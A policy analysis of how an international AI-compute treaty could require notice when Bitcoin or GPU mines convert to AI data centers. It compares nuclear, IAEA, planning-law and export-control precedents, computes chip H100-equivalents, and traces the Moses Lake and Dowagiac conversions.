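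Four of the criteria cover increases in the frequency of an accident, the likelihood of an equipment malfunction, and the consequences of either. Small increases are acceptable because the threshold is "more than a minimal increase." Two others ask whether the change could cause a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new kind of result. The seventh covers design limits for the barriers that hold in radioactive material. The last applies if the operator departs from the calculation method in the safety report, which prevents operators from passing the other tests by changing the method.

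If a change meets any of the eight criteria or requires altering the plant's technical specifications, the operator must obtain a license amendment before making it. Otherwise the operator can proceed, but must record why no amendment was necessary and send the NRC a summary at least every two years. Inspectors check a sample.

Most of this would transfer well to AI sites. An operator would record a routine refresh in its own files and would not have to give notice. The criterion on calculation methods is particularly worth copying, because an operator near a limit in H100-equivalents would be tempted to switch number formats or average over a different period.

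The NRC has also had trouble with the method, mostly with the description that operators compare a change to. For years, the operator of the Millstone plant in Connecticut moved all of a reactor's fuel into a storage pool during refueling, although the safety report treated moving about a third as normal. This came to light in the 1990s, and the NRC found similar discrepancies at other plants. In 1999 it rewrote the criteria, partly because the old wording, read strictly, required approval for even trivial increases in risk.

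A more expensive failure followed at San Onofre in California. Between 2009 and 2011, Southern California Edison replaced the plant's steam generators, the large heat exchangers that turn reactor heat into steam. The new ones fit in the same place and did the same job, but each had 9,727 tubes instead of 9,350, along with other design changes. Edison requested license amendments for a few related points and self-screened the rest. In January 2012, a tube leaked in a generator that had been in service for less than a year, and inspectors found severe, unexpected wear. Edison permanently closed both reactors in 2013.

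The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the agency had missed a chance to question Edison's screening during a 2009 inspection. But NRC specialists disagreed about whether a proper screening would have led to an amendment, so the case doesn't prove that earlier notice would have prevented the leak. It does show how much a design can change while still being classed as a replacement. The NRC could at least review Edison's written reasoning afterwards, and a treaty body would want to be able to do the same.

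Self-screening also relies on a regulator that can enter the plant at any time and a company that could lose a valuable license. A government trying to hide a conversion faces neither constraint. The method is probably best for ordinary operators at declared sites, with inspectors using other evidence to look for undeclared sites.

### When nuclear inspectors hear about a new facility

The safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) are the closest precedent for a treaty because they depend on notice from governments. Under the IAEA's 1972 model agreement, each country must supply *design information* on the purpose, capacity, location and layout of every nuclear facility, and on how nuclear material moves through it. The country must also report changes that matter for safeguards, early enough for the IAEA to adjust its inspections. Replacing a pump with one of the same kind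 would not normally need to be reported. Inspectors verify the design on site and can return to check it.

A technical annex sets the deadline for new facilities. Under its standard 1976 text, known as Code 3.1, a country had to submit design information at least 180 days before nuclear material first arrived. The MIRI draft similarly requires notice before AI chips move, but only 14 days ahead. The weakness of Code 3.1 was that a country could lawfully build a complete plant in secret if it met the 180-day deadline.

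After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered how much Iraq had built without telling them, so the IAEA's board changed Code 3.1 in 1992. Under modified Code 3.1, a country reports a new facility as soon as it decides to build it or authorizes construction, whichever comes first. The country then provides more detail at fixed stages, including a full questionnaire at least 180 days before construction starts and another, based on the finished building, at least 180 days before nuclear material arrives.

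Iran has been subject to both versions. In 2002, opponents of Iran's government revealed that the country was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran replied that the old code had not yet required it to report the plant, and in February 2003 it accepted the modified code. In March 2007, after the UN Security Council tightened sanctions, Iran announced that it was returning to the 1976 text. The IAEA answered that neither side could change the annex alone. In September 2009, Iran told the IAEA about a second enrichment plant, Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom.

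Fordow was partly a conversion. Iran said the tunnels were part of a program to shelter important organizations from attack, and that it assigned them to enrichment only in the second half of 2007, after it had returned to the old code. The IAEA had satellite images of construction there between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006, and information that work on the enrichment design had begun in 2006. If Iran made the decision in 2006, it broke the modified code even by its own account of when that code stopped applying. The dispute was over when a general-purpose tunnel became an enrichment plant, and the best evidence of that was in Iran's files.

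Iran applied the modified code again under the 2015 nuclear deal and stopped in February 2021. The disagreement has lasted most of two decades, though the text is quite clear. A treaty on AI computing would need to state that no party can withdraw from the notice rule while remaining in the treaty.

A duty to report at the decision stage can be valuable even when a country ignores it. In June 2011 the IAEA's board found Syria in breach over a building at Dair Alzour that Israel had bombed in 2007. The IAEA had concluded that the building was very likely a reactor, and the board found a breach partly because Syria had never supplied the building's design information. The board didn't need to show that the reactor had ever run. An unreported mine conversion could be a breach in the same way.

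A decision is hard to use as a trigger for notice because it leaves little trace. A board might discuss a conversion for a year, approve a study, sign a provisional lease and then change its mind. For AI sites, the treaty could require notice at the first of several dated acts, such as signing a construction contract or ordering AI chips for the site. Officials would have documents to compare, and operators would know when the notice period had begun.

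### Change of use in English planning law

English planning law is the only one of these regimes that has long regulated what a place is used for. The Town and Country Planning Act 1990 requires permission for building work and, separately, for a "material change in the use" of land or buildings. An owner can usually refit the inside of a building without permission, but needs it to turn a shop into a factory, even if the building itself doesn't change.

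The owner first decides whether a change is material and, if it is, should apply for permission before making it. An owner who is unsure can ask the local council for a certificate that a planned use is lawful. If the council thinks someone has changed a use without permission, it can issue an enforcement notice, which the owner can appeal to a government inspector. Ignoring the notice is an offense, though failing to apply generally is not.

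To keep minor changes out of the system, the government groups similar uses into classes, and a move within a class needs no permission. This helps shops but works less well for data centers. Councils have often treated data centers as storage and distribution, the class that covers warehouses, so a warehouse owner might be able to fill the building with servers without changing its class. The classes date from 1987 and group uses by their effects on neighbors, such as noise and traffic. A treaty drafter who borrowed categories made for another purpose, such as ERCOT's single class for mines and data centers, would bring the same gaps into the treaty.

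English courts have also considered whether doing more of the same thing can amount to a change of use. In *Guildford Rural District Council v Penny* (1959), the number of caravans on a field had grown from 8 to 27. The Court of Appeal accepted that growth could in principle be a material change, but refused to overturn a finding that it was not one in this case. Later courts have asked whether the increase altered the character of the use. In 2012 the Court of Appeal dismissed a Hertfordshire council's challenge over a scrapyard that was handling much more metal than before, because an inspector had found that the character of the use had not changed.

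This approach probably wouldn't catch the growth that matters for AI. A hall that went from 17 chips to 13,800 would keep the same character, and neighbors might notice little beyond the cooling fans. Drafters can use purpose to identify when a mine starts to run AI, but they would need a numerical threshold for growth after that.

The answer can also depend on the area an official examines. Since a 1972 case, *Burdle*, inspectors have begun by identifying the "planning unit," usually the whole area that one occupier uses for related activities. Ten AI racks might be a minor sideline if the unit is a 100-acre mine, but a complete change of use if it is the shed that contains them. Chemical-weapons rules on mixtures raise a similar question about the whole and its parts. A treaty that used "site" without defining it would let an operator choose the boundary that made AI computing's share of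 the site smallest.

Concealment is a further weakness, because English law limits the time for enforcement, now generally to ten years. Alan Beesley, a landowner in Hertfordshire, obtained permission for a hay barn and built a house disguised as one. After living there for four years, then the limit for some breaches, he applied for a certificate that the house was lawful. In 2011 the Supreme Court refused to let him benefit from the deception, and Parliament later gave councils more time to act against concealed breaches. A mining hall with AI racks inside would be just as hard to recognize from the road. If a treaty gave conversions an amnesty after some years, it would have to exclude hidden ones.

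### Types of test

Most of these regulators combine several kinds of test. EPA excludes routine replacement and then measures emissions. ERCOT's proposal would have owners screen their own changes before ERCOT reviews the results. The table lists each method separately, with its main problem at a site that already has its power.

| Type of test | What the person deciding compares | Where regulators use it | Problem at a converting site |
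|---|---|---|---|
| Like-for-like | The function and design of the new equipment with those of the old | Clean Air Act, routine replacement | Separates mining ASICs from AI chips, but also passes a new generation of AI chips with four times the capacity |
| Numeric | A measured value with a fixed limit | ERCOT's 75 MW and 50 percent; EPA's 40 tons a year | Misses a conversion on unchanged power if the limit is in megawatts, and goes out of date if it is in operations a second |
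| Purpose | What the site was for with what it is for now | NERC's "repurposing"; English change of use | Leaves room to argue about what counts as a different purpose, and misses growth after the first AI chips |
| Self-screening | A planned change with written criteria and a description of the site | 10 CFR 50.59; ERCOT's proposed review | Works only if the description is accurate and the operator is honest |
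| Cumulative | The total of all changes over a period with a limit | Clean Air Act, about five years | Needs a fixed starting date and records that survive a change of owner |

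## Replacing the processors

The like-for-like test from air-pollution law works best when the old and new equipment can't do each other's jobs. Mining ASICs and AI chips can't, so a change of processor is the natural first candidate for triggering notice.

### Mining machines

Bitcoin miners run the SHA-256 hash function twice for every guess. The function puts a block of data through 64 rounds of simple steps on 32-bit numbers, such as adding them and rotating their bits. A mining ASIC performs these steps in fixed circuits, repeated many times across the chip, so it can't be reprogrammed. It has almost no memory because miners don't need to store failed guesses.

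Running an AI model mostly involves multiplying large tables of numbers. The basic step is the *multiply-accumulate*, in which the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The chip also needs fast memory close by to hold the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A mining ASIC has neither the multiplying circuits nor the memory.

If the trigger depended on the type of processor, a site would have to give notice when it replaced mining ASICs with AI chips, but not when it replaced them with newer mining ASICs. Inspectors could check which had happened by opening a machine, since a mining board holds dozens of small identical chips and little else.

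The treaty has to specify which operations count toward a chip's speed. The first American controls on AI chips, in October 2022, measured speed in "operations" without defining the word, and a technical note mentioned bitwise operations. One commenter objected that the note could cover any kind of data processing, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Hashing consists almost entirely of bitwise operations and additions. A recent mining machine computes about 200 trillion hashes a second, and at roughly 2,500 steps per hash it would score as high as a thousand H100s. The 2022 rule still didn't cover mining machines, because it also had a test for how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. A treaty that copied only the operation count would have put every Bitcoin mine on the register. In 2023, BIS changed the measure to count multiply-accumulates,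 on which a mining ASIC scores zero.

### Former Ethereum mines

Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, was harder to mine with ASICs. Its designers chose a hash function that had to read from a large data file, which had grown to about 5 GB by 2022. Graphics cards (GPUs) had enough memory for this, so most Ethereum miners used them. Just before mining ended, the network was computing roughly 900 trillion hashes a second. Nvidia's RTX 3080, a gaming card from 2020, computed about 100 million, so the network was equivalent to around nine million of them.

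On September 15, 2022, Ethereum stopped using mining to confirm transactions and began relying on people who deposit coins. Nobody kept a count of where the cards went. Some miners moved to smaller coins such as Ethereum Classic, whose hash rate jumped and then fell back because the rewards couldn't support so many machines. Many others sold their cards, which pushed down second-hand prices. A few companies found other customers. HIVE, a Canadian miner with about 38,000 Nvidia GPUs, began renting some of them out for AI and other computing. Smolaks lists CoreWeave, now a major supplier of rented AI chips, among the companies that began as miners. It mined Ethereum but built its AI business mostly on new data-center GPUs.

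Most mining cards were poorly suited to large AI jobs. Miners usually attached each card to a cheap computer through a single slow connection, which is enough for mining's guesses but too slow for cards to exchange partial results during a large AI job. A single card could still do small jobs. For example, a gaming card could run Stable Diffusion, an image generator released to the public a few weeks before Ethereum's switch.

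A GPU mine can therefore become an AI site without new chips, and a trigger that depends on new processors would not cover the conversion. By the formula below, a mine with 10,000 RTX 3080s has about 1,200 H100-equivalents, enough to need a license under Aguirre's proposal. But few such mines are left, and their cards are getting old, so designing the whole rule around them would be a mistake.

### From product names to a formula

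The simplest legal definition of an AI chip is a list of products. Inspectors can quickly check chips against a list, but it goes out of date with the next product launch. A list from 2021 would have included Nvidia's A100 and missed the H100.

A limit based on processing speed doesn't need a new entry for each product, but it also becomes outdated. The Bureau of Export Administration (1994), which later became BIS, raised the speed at which it classed a computer as a supercomputer from 195 million to 1,500 million theoretical operations a second. The Bureau of Export Administration (2002) raised a limit for single microprocessors from 6,500 million to 12,000 million. An H100 performs about 80,000 times as many operations a second as the 2002 limit, though the two figures count operations differently.

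The formulas also became outdated. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the old formula no longer separated cheap machines built from ordinary processors from specially ordered supercomputers. The old formula took account of arithmetic on short numbers, while its replacement counted only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more. That suited the scientific computing of the time, but AI developers have since moved to 16-bit and shorter numbers. One of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, the generation after the H100, is only slightly faster than an H100 on 64-bit numbers but about two and a half times as fast on 16-bit numbers. If a treaty had fixed the 2006 formula permanently, inspectors would now be measuring 64-bit performance instead of the short-number performance that matters for AI.

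The current American measure is *total processing performance* (TPP), which Scher and colleagues also use:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × MacTOPS × the bit length of the numbers being multiplied. MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulates the chip can do each second, and the factor of 2 counts the multiplication and the addition separately. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest result counts. Makers usually publish operations per second, which already include the factor of 2, so TPP is that speed, in trillions, times the bit length. Dividing a chip's TPP by the H100's 15,824 gives its H100-equivalents.

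The speed must also be "non-sparse," meaning that it doesn't assume the chip can skip many multiplications by zero. Nvidia often advertises speeds that do assume this, which doubles the figure. For example, it advertises a 16-bit speed of 360,000 trillion operations a second for its GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs, but the formula uses 180,000 trillion.

The table applies the formula to makers' published speeds. The last two columns show how many of each item it takes to exceed the MIRI draft's threshold by speed or by memory.

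| Hardware | Speed used (trillion operations a second) | TPP | H100-equivalents | To exceed by speed | To exceed by memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mining ASIC | 0 | 0 | 0 | Never | Never |
| AMD Radeon RX 580, 8 GB (2017) | 6.2, 32-bit | 198 | 0.0125 | About 1,280 | 161 |
| Nvidia RTX 3080, 10 GB (2020) | 119, 16-bit | 1,904 | 0.12 | 133 | 129 |
| Nvidia H100, 80 GB (2022) | 989, 16-bit | 15,824 | 1 | 17 | 17 |
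| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 rack (2024) | 180,000, 16-bit | 2.88 million | 182 | 1 | 1 |

One modern rack exceeds the threshold more than eleven times over. The RX 580, a favorite of Ethereum miners, barely registers by speed.

The number of old cards needed to match an H100 also depends on the number format. It takes 80 RX 580s by TPP, 160 if both chips run 16-bit numbers and about 320 if both run 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* uses 8-bit speeds to calculate H100-equivalents. All three methods agree closely for recent Nvidia chips, so negotiators could choose any of them, provided the treaty specifies which.

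### Counting every chip that could run AI

The MIRI draft counts repurposable hardware because Scher and colleagues see no clear line between AI chips and other advanced chips. Counting it also prevents operators from avoiding the rules by relabeling hardware. In 2021, Nvidia sold a line of GPUs only for cryptocurrency mining. The fastest, the CMP 170HX, reportedly used the same chip design as the A100, Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time, but with much of its arithmetic slowed down. A definition based on the maker's intended use would have exempted those cards, even if somebody later found a way to restore their speed.

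BIS is more selective. Its 2023 rules consider a chip's TPP, its performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area) and whether the maker designed or marketed it for data centers, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. The law-firm alert *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment* explains that the density test is meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match a restricted one. BIS dropped its test of how fast chips exchange data, which Nvidia had designed its chips for China to pass.

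The lower of BIS's two control levels starts at a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2, or 2,400 with a density of 1.6, according to Export Compliance Daily. The RTX 3080 scores 1,904 on a chip of about 628 square millimeters, a density of roughly 3.0, so it falls just outside that level. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, BIS also exempted some gaming chips, though it still controls the fastest ones. It also left out routers, network security appliances and DNA-sequencing appliances, which it doesn't count as general-purpose computers even if they contain a restricted chip.

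The MIRI draft has no such exemptions, and its cluster definition covers chips that are merely in the same building. An internet café with 129 gaming PCs, each with an RTX 3080, would be a covered chip cluster. So might an animation studio's rendering machines. Scher and colleagues list "every supercomputer" as an example, which would include one that only forecasts the weather. They accept that military and intelligence data centers could exceed the threshold without doing any AI work, and they propose monitoring these sites less intrusively rather than exempting them.

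The owner of a former GPU mine would have even more paperwork. If the owner sold 10,000 RTX 3080s to gamers in 200 lots, the draft, read literally, would require 200 transfer notices, even though nobody involved intended to use the cards for AI.

This breadth is defensible for the register, because inspectors can visit a wrongly listed site once and then monitor it lightly. It makes much less sense for a notice of conversion, because a café that bought new gaming PCs would have to report a conversion that hadn't happened.

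A narrower test could draw on Scher and colleagues' own commentary, which notes that inspectors could currently recognize AI chips by their large amount of high-bandwidth memory (stacks of fast memory placed beside the processor) and their specialized circuits for multiplying tables of numbers. The H100 has both. The RTX 3080 has the circuits but ordinary graphics memory, and the RX 580 has neither. Applying the conversion trigger only to chips with both features would exclude cafés, most rendering studios and old mines.

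It would also exclude some AI hardware. Groq's chips, which companies use to run trained models quickly, have no high-bandwidth memory. Scher and Thiergart also warn that training spread over many sites makes it riskier to exclude any category of computing. A drafter could cover most of this gap with a second, much higher limit for all other chips capable of AI work, say 1,000 H100-equivalents at one site. Reaching that limit would take about 8,300 RTX 3080s or 80,000 RX 580s.

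Programmable chips would need a separate rule because their theoretical speed depends on the circuit design their owner loads after purchase. When a commenter raised this problem, BIS considered writing a practical manual but decided to simplify the formula instead. A treaty could assume the fastest configuration the maker has published, which would overstate the computing power of some sites but give operators fewer grounds for dispute.

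### Refreshing a declared AI site

The capacity gained by replacing the chips at a declared AI site is less certain than the usual figure suggests. If energy efficiency improves 1.6 times a year, the rate Scher and Thiergart cite, an operator who replaced all the chips after four years and used the same power would have about 6.6 times the capacity (1.6⁴). Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a lower rate, at which the site would have about 3.8 times the capacity.

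Chipmakers' figures are higher. AMD's *From Chips to Clusters* sets a goal of making whole racks 20 times as energy-efficient between 2024 and 2030, an improvement of about 1.65 times a year. This is a target set by a company that sells chips, and AMD says its progress report for 2026 relies partly on modeled estimates.

Nvidia's published figures support the lower rate once they are converted to a common unit. BOND, an investment firm, reproduces Nvidia's comparison of what a $1 billion data center could contain in different years. In 2020 it was 28,000 GPUs drawing 25 MW and performing 17 billion billion AI operations a second. In 2024 it was 11,000 GPUs drawing 21 MW and performing 220 billion billion, a thirteenfold increase. Most of the increase seems to come from using shorter numbers, because the 2020 speed per GPU is close to the A100's advertised speed on 16-bit numbers, while the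 2024 speed matches Blackwell's on 4-bit numbers. Measured by TPP, the 2020 data center has about 8,800 H100-equivalents and the 2024 one about 27,800. Capacity per megawatt therefore grew 3.7 times in four years, or 1.39 times a year, almost exactly Epoch's rate. Treaty drafters should probably expect capacity on the same power to grow about fourfold in four years, and treat 6.6 times as the high end.

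The table shows what three possible triggers would register in each case. In the first row, NVL72 racks drawing 130 kW each fill an 18 MW site in place of H100 servers.

| Refresh | Number of chips | Power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 MW site, H100 servers to NVL72 racks | 13,800 to 10,000 | Unchanged | 13,800 to 25,200 |
| Nvidia's $1 billion data center, 2020 to 2024 | 28,000 to 11,000 | 25 MW to 21 MW | 8,800 to 27,800 |
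| 18 MW site, four years at 1.4 times a year | Depends on the chips | Unchanged | 13,800 to 53,000 |
| 18 MW site, four years at 1.6 times a year | Depends on the chips | Unchanged | 13,800 to 90,000 |

A trigger based on the number of chips would be the worst choice. In the first two rows, the number falls while capacity rises, because each new chip uses more power. Gwennap's *It's Getting Hot In Here* puts Nvidia's V100 at 300 watts, the A100 at 400 to 500 and the H100 at 700. A rising count can also understate the growth in capacity. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which helps make Google's TPUs, shipped about 65 percent more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, while their total computing capacity doubled.

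It isn't obvious what counts as one chip. Each Blackwell GPU contains two large pieces of silicon. In 2025 Nvidia named its next rack the NVL144, counting the pieces, but later went back to NVL72, which counts GPUs. Racks are no better as a unit because the computing in each one can grow so much. DataCenterNews reports an AMD projection that two racks in 2030 would match the computing of 570 racks from 2024.

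Power use is easy to measure and would reveal an expansion of the site, but not a replacement of its processors. An operator can also get more computing from the same power supply without replacing its chips. NVIDIA's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* advertises software that fits up to 40 percent more GPUs into the same power budget.

H100-equivalents are the only one of the three measures that rises in every row, but they still understate how much AI work a site can do, especially when it is answering users' questions. Moving from H100 servers to NVL72 racks raises capacity per kilowatt by about 80 percent, while NVIDIA's *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt* claims up to 50 times the output per megawatt on one model, DeepSeek-R1. That figure is the seller's best case and includes gains from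 faster memory, faster links, shorter number formats and better software. Epoch AI estimates a smaller difference, with the world's capacity to run AI agents growing 4.6 times in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6 times. TPP is adequate for a treaty that limits training operations, as the MIRI draft does, but a treaty that limits how many AI systems a country can run would miss much of the growth if it relied on TPP.

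A trigger on H100-equivalents also has the opposite problem, because almost every full refresh would set it off. If notice were due whenever a declared site doubled its capacity, a full refresh after four years would always require notice. An operator could avoid this by replacing a quarter of the chips each year. At an 18 MW site full of H100s, replacing the first quarter of the chips with ones 3.8 times as efficient would add about 9,800 H100-equivalents, a rise of 71 percent. The increases in the following years would also be below 100 percent.

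It would be better to record processor replacements at declared sites in the register and require advance notice only when a site's total computing capacity crosses a fixed limit used elsewhere in the treaty, such as a licensing threshold. An operator couldn't avoid a limit on the total by replacing processors slowly, and a small site that went from 20 chips to 40 wouldn't have to send notice. The site in the last row, at 90,000 H100-equivalents, would be just under Aguirre's limit of 101,000.

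## Cooling, power density and building work

AI chips are usually the last expensive equipment to arrive when a mine is converted. By then the owner has spent months on cooling, wiring and sometimes a new building, and most of that work leaves a dated contract or permit. If notice were due when the work began, inspectors could visit before it was finished. But mines and factories also replace transformers and buy better cooling for their own purposes, and some AI chips can be installed with hardly any building work.

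### How tightly the heat is packed

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. A 20 MW cryptocurrency mine and a 20 MW AI hall give off about the same amount of heat, but the AI hall usually packs it into far fewer racks. With *air cooling*, fans blow cool air through the machines and push the warm air out. With *direct liquid cooling*, pumps send liquid through metal plates clamped to the chips, and a second loop carries the heat to equipment outdoors. With *immersion cooling*, operators lower whole machines into tanks of a fluid that doesn't conduct electricity. The fluid touches every part of the machine, so a tank is probably poor evidence of which chips its owner plans to run.

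*From Bitcoin to AI* (2025), by the analyst Bajarin, puts a typical air-cooled mining rack at about 10 kW and a current frontier AI rack at 120 to 180 kW. Bajarin considers liquid cooling mandatory above roughly 30 to 40 kW. Some mines are already above that range, so a treaty threshold set there would not separate them from AI sites. Bitdeer, a mining company that also rents out AI computing, describes modern mining halls that can supply more than 50 kW to each cabinet in *How Bitcoin Data Centers Power the HPC Era* (2026).

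| Equipment | Power per rack or cabinet | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Older internet data center | 5 to 10 kW | Bitdeer |
| Air-cooled mining rack | About 10 kW | Bajarin |
| Rack with one eight-chip H100 server | About 10 kW | Eight chips at 1.3 kW each |
| Modern AI servers | Often more than 40 kW | Bitdeer |
| Dense mining cabinet | More than 50 kW | Bitdeer |
| Current frontier AI rack | 120 to 180 kW | Bajarin |
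| Nvidia systems planned for the end of 2027 | More than 500 kW | Smolaks |

A rule based on power density alone would not reliably separate AI racks from mining racks in the middle of the table. A dense mining cabinet can draw more power than some AI racks, and a rack holding a single H100 server draws about as much as an old-fashioned mining rack.

Owners also tend to build for more heat than their first chips will produce. Bajarin advises miners to plan for racks of 200 kW. Smolaks reports that Applied Digital, which began in mining, designed its first AI building at Ellendale, North Dakota, for racks of more than 300 kW. So the density specified in a construction contract is more informative than the density on opening day.

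### The works and what they cost

Cooling is often the largest job in a conversion, but there are several others. The table follows Bajarin's list and adds an ordinary reason the owner of a mine or factory might do similar work.

| Work | Typical mine | AI hall | Ordinary reason for similar work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling | Fans and simple airflow control | Liquid loops, with pumping units that handle several megawatts | New liquid-cooled mining machines |
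| Electrical distribution | 208 to 240 volts | 480 volts or more, with new transformers and switchgear | Worn-out transformers |
| Backup power | Little or none | Generators sized at 1.2 to 2 times the computing load, plus batteries | A factory that can't afford an outage |
| Power quality | Machines that tolerate voltage dips | Batteries, supercapacitors or filters | Grid rules on riding through dips |
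| Grid connection | One or two lines and a few transformers | Spare lines and transformers | A larger mine |
| Network | A basic internet connection | Fast links between racks and fiber routes out of the site | A data-center tenant with no AI chips |
| Structure | Light framing | Floors that can carry heavier racks, or a new building | Repairs |

Fiber may be the most useful sign in the table. A mine has almost no reason to pay for several high-capacity fiber routes, so a contract for them is a fairly clear sign that the site is leaving mining. It doesn't prove that AI chips are coming, because ordinary data centers need those routes too. A mine near an existing data-center cluster may need only a short connection to convert, which would be easy to overlook.

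Electrical equipment gives the longest warning because it takes so long to arrive. Bajarin reports waits of two to three years for large substation transformers and one to two years for medium-voltage transformers and switchgear. An owner who needs a new high-voltage line may also wait years for permits and construction. Inspectors would therefore have a lot of time if the owner hadn't ordered in advance, but several companies now order equipment before they have a customer.

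An AI data center also costs much more to build than a mine. Bajarin puts the cost of an air-cooled mine at a few hundred thousand dollars per megawatt and that of a liquid-cooled AI data center at $6 million to $8 million. A site with enough spare equipment for staff to repair any part without shutting down costs $10 million to $13 million per megawatt. If a mine costs $300,000 per megawatt, his figures imply a gap of at least twentyfold, though he calls it roughly tenfold.

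The two conversions with published budgets are close to his range. At Moses Lake, Keel committed $128.7 million to Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment, for 18 MW, or about $7.2 million per megawatt. Hyperscale Data, which is converting part of a mine in Dowagiac, Michigan, expects to spend $100 million to $120 million on the first 20 MW, or $5 million to $6 million per megawatt. Keel demolished its mining building and Hyperscale Data is refitting its own, so keeping the building seems to save less than one might expect. However, the two budgets may not cover the same items, since Keel's figure is for a single contract.

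Spending is more useful as evidence than as a trigger for notice. If a company said it was only improving the cooling of its mining machines but was spending $6 million per megawatt, inspectors would have good reason to visit. The cost gap is wide enough that a treaty could require notice once an owner spends more than, say, $2 million per megawatt on a site, well above what Bajarin reports for mines and well below either conversion. But the host and tenant could split the spending so that neither exceeded the threshold, which would also need regular adjustment for inflation. EPA's attempt to define routine replacement by cost also suggests that owners would put a good deal of effort into the accounting.

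### Liquid-cooled mines and air-cooled AI

A cryptocurrency miner that replaces fan-cooled ASICs with liquid-cooled ones installs pumps, pipes and outdoor cooling units, and may also need heavier wiring. This is a routine refresh because the hall still only computes hashes, but it involves some of the same building work as an AI conversion.

How often that happens is unclear. Bajarin wrote in November 2025 that almost no mining site had the cooling that dense AI racks need. Bitdeer says that many liquid-cooled mining machines come in standard rack sizes and that owners can sometimes reuse the racks, power distribution and cooling for AI. Bitdeer has an interest in showing that mines make good AI sites, and it doesn't say how many mines have such equipment. Both could be right if liquid cooling is common at a few large companies and rare elsewhere. Bajarin and Bitdeer agree that an owner would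 usually still have to upgrade the network and make the power supply more reliable.

A treaty could handle false alarms of this kind by exempting mining equipment, provided the owner declares that the new cooling is for ASICs and lets inspectors check the hashes. But an owner could then install liquid cooling for ASICs without giving notice and replace the ASICs with AI chips two years later, when the building would need little further work. To close this gap, the exemption could end when the mining machines leave, and the owner would have to give notice before putting anything else on the same cooling loop.

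A real conversion can also involve too little building work to serve as a warning. A rack with one H100 server gives off about as much heat as a mining rack, so a mining hall's air cooling could in principle handle it. Three such racks would hold 24 chips, above the MIRI draft's threshold of 16. A 20 MW mine converted this way could hold about 15,000 H100s without liquid cooling. The hall would probably still need better power and a faster network, at least for training large models. An owner who only wanted to answer users' questions, or to run jobs that could restart after an outage, might do without much of that. If older GPUs move to cheap sites without backup power, as Wicks predicted for Hut 8, their owners would have little reason to build anything.

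GPU mines are a more extreme case because renting a mining card to an AI customer, as HIVE did, doesn't change the heat it can give off. A notice rule triggered by building work would therefore not cover the change of use.

Prefabricated equipment causes similar trouble. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a data center with the capacity of 100 H100s can fit in a 12-meter container. That is six times the MIRI threshold. A truck could deliver the container to a mine that already has the power, and the owner would need to add at most a concrete pad and a cable. Even for larger sites, manufacturers now do much of the assembly elsewhere. Keel's contract with Vertiv includes manufacturing and testing at the factory, so much of the building work for Moses Lake takes place in a factory that monitors would be unlikely to watch.

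### Two conversions, stage by stage

Keel had signed its contract with Vertiv by the time of its 2025 annual filing, probably before it switched off the Moses Lake mine on April 28, 2026. According to Data Center Frontier, a Washington State stormwater permit for the construction site took effect on June 1. The state's record lists the project as starting on June 8 and ending on December 3, 2027. Construction will disturb all six acres and use more than 1,000 cubic yards of concrete.

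Keel Infrastructure (2026) announced on August 10 that the first Vertiv modules had arrived and it was signing its final fiber contracts. By late August the mining building was gone, but Keel still lacked some permits for the new one. It then broke ground in the third quarter, according to MarketBeat's *Bitfarms Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*, which uses Keel's former name. In November Keel still had no tenant and was paying for construction itself.

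Hyperscale Data, by contrast, bought equipment before it had a customer. On May 11, 2026, it announced that it had ordered and paid for key electrical equipment for Dowagiac, enough for about half of a planned 30 MW (Hyperscale Data, 2026). On June 24, it announced a ten-year contract to host 20 MW for a California company that rents out AI computing. By then it had started refitting about 60,000 square feet of the building, and 28 MW of mining was still running. The company planned to move power from mining to AI gradually as each part of the new hall opened.

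That plan changed after about two months. According to Hyperscale Data, the customer inspected the building, the two companies agreed to end mining immediately, and the last machines were shut off on September 1. In June the company had expected all 20 MW to be running in the fourth quarter, with the first revenue possibly arriving in late September. By November 19, it was promising 10 MW in December and the other 10 MW by the end of March 2027.

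Keel may not finish the building work. CryptoPotato's *From Bitcoin to AI*, citing a regulatory filing, reports that the company still needs $74.8 million by March to complete it and had $17 million in unrestricted cash at the end of September. Keel has also given up an option on another 10 MW near Moses Lake. If notice were due at the first equipment order, some notices would be for AI sites that never opened. These errors would do little harm as long as the treaty body could cancel a notice. An owner might report every six months whether the project was continuing, and the notice could lapse if nobody had installed chips after three years.

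### Days of warning

The table counts the days from each stage to the first AI power. For Moses Lake it uses the project's listed end date, December 3, 2027. Keel has promised only that the site will have power during 2027, so the true figures may be lower. If power came on July 1, each would fall by 155 days. Hyperscale Data hasn't named a day in December 2026, so its figures are ranges based on December 1 and December 31.

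| Site | Stage | Date | Days before first AI power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moses Lake | Mining ends | April 28, 2026 | 584 |
| Moses Lake | Stormwater permit takes effect | June 1, 2026 | 550 |
| Moses Lake | Project starts, according to the state record | June 8, 2026 | 543 |
| Moses Lake | Keel announces the first equipment delivery | August 10, 2026 | 480 |
| Dowagiac | Hyperscale Data announces that it has paid for equipment | May 11, 2026 | 204 to 234 |
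| Dowagiac | Hyperscale Data announces the contract, with the refit under way | June 24, 2026 | 160 to 190 |
| Dowagiac | Mining ends | September 1, 2026 | 91 to 121 |

Chips have to arrive before anyone can switch them on, so the warning before delivery would be somewhat shorter than the warning before they are switched on. Every stage in the table still gives several times the 14 days in the MIRI draft.

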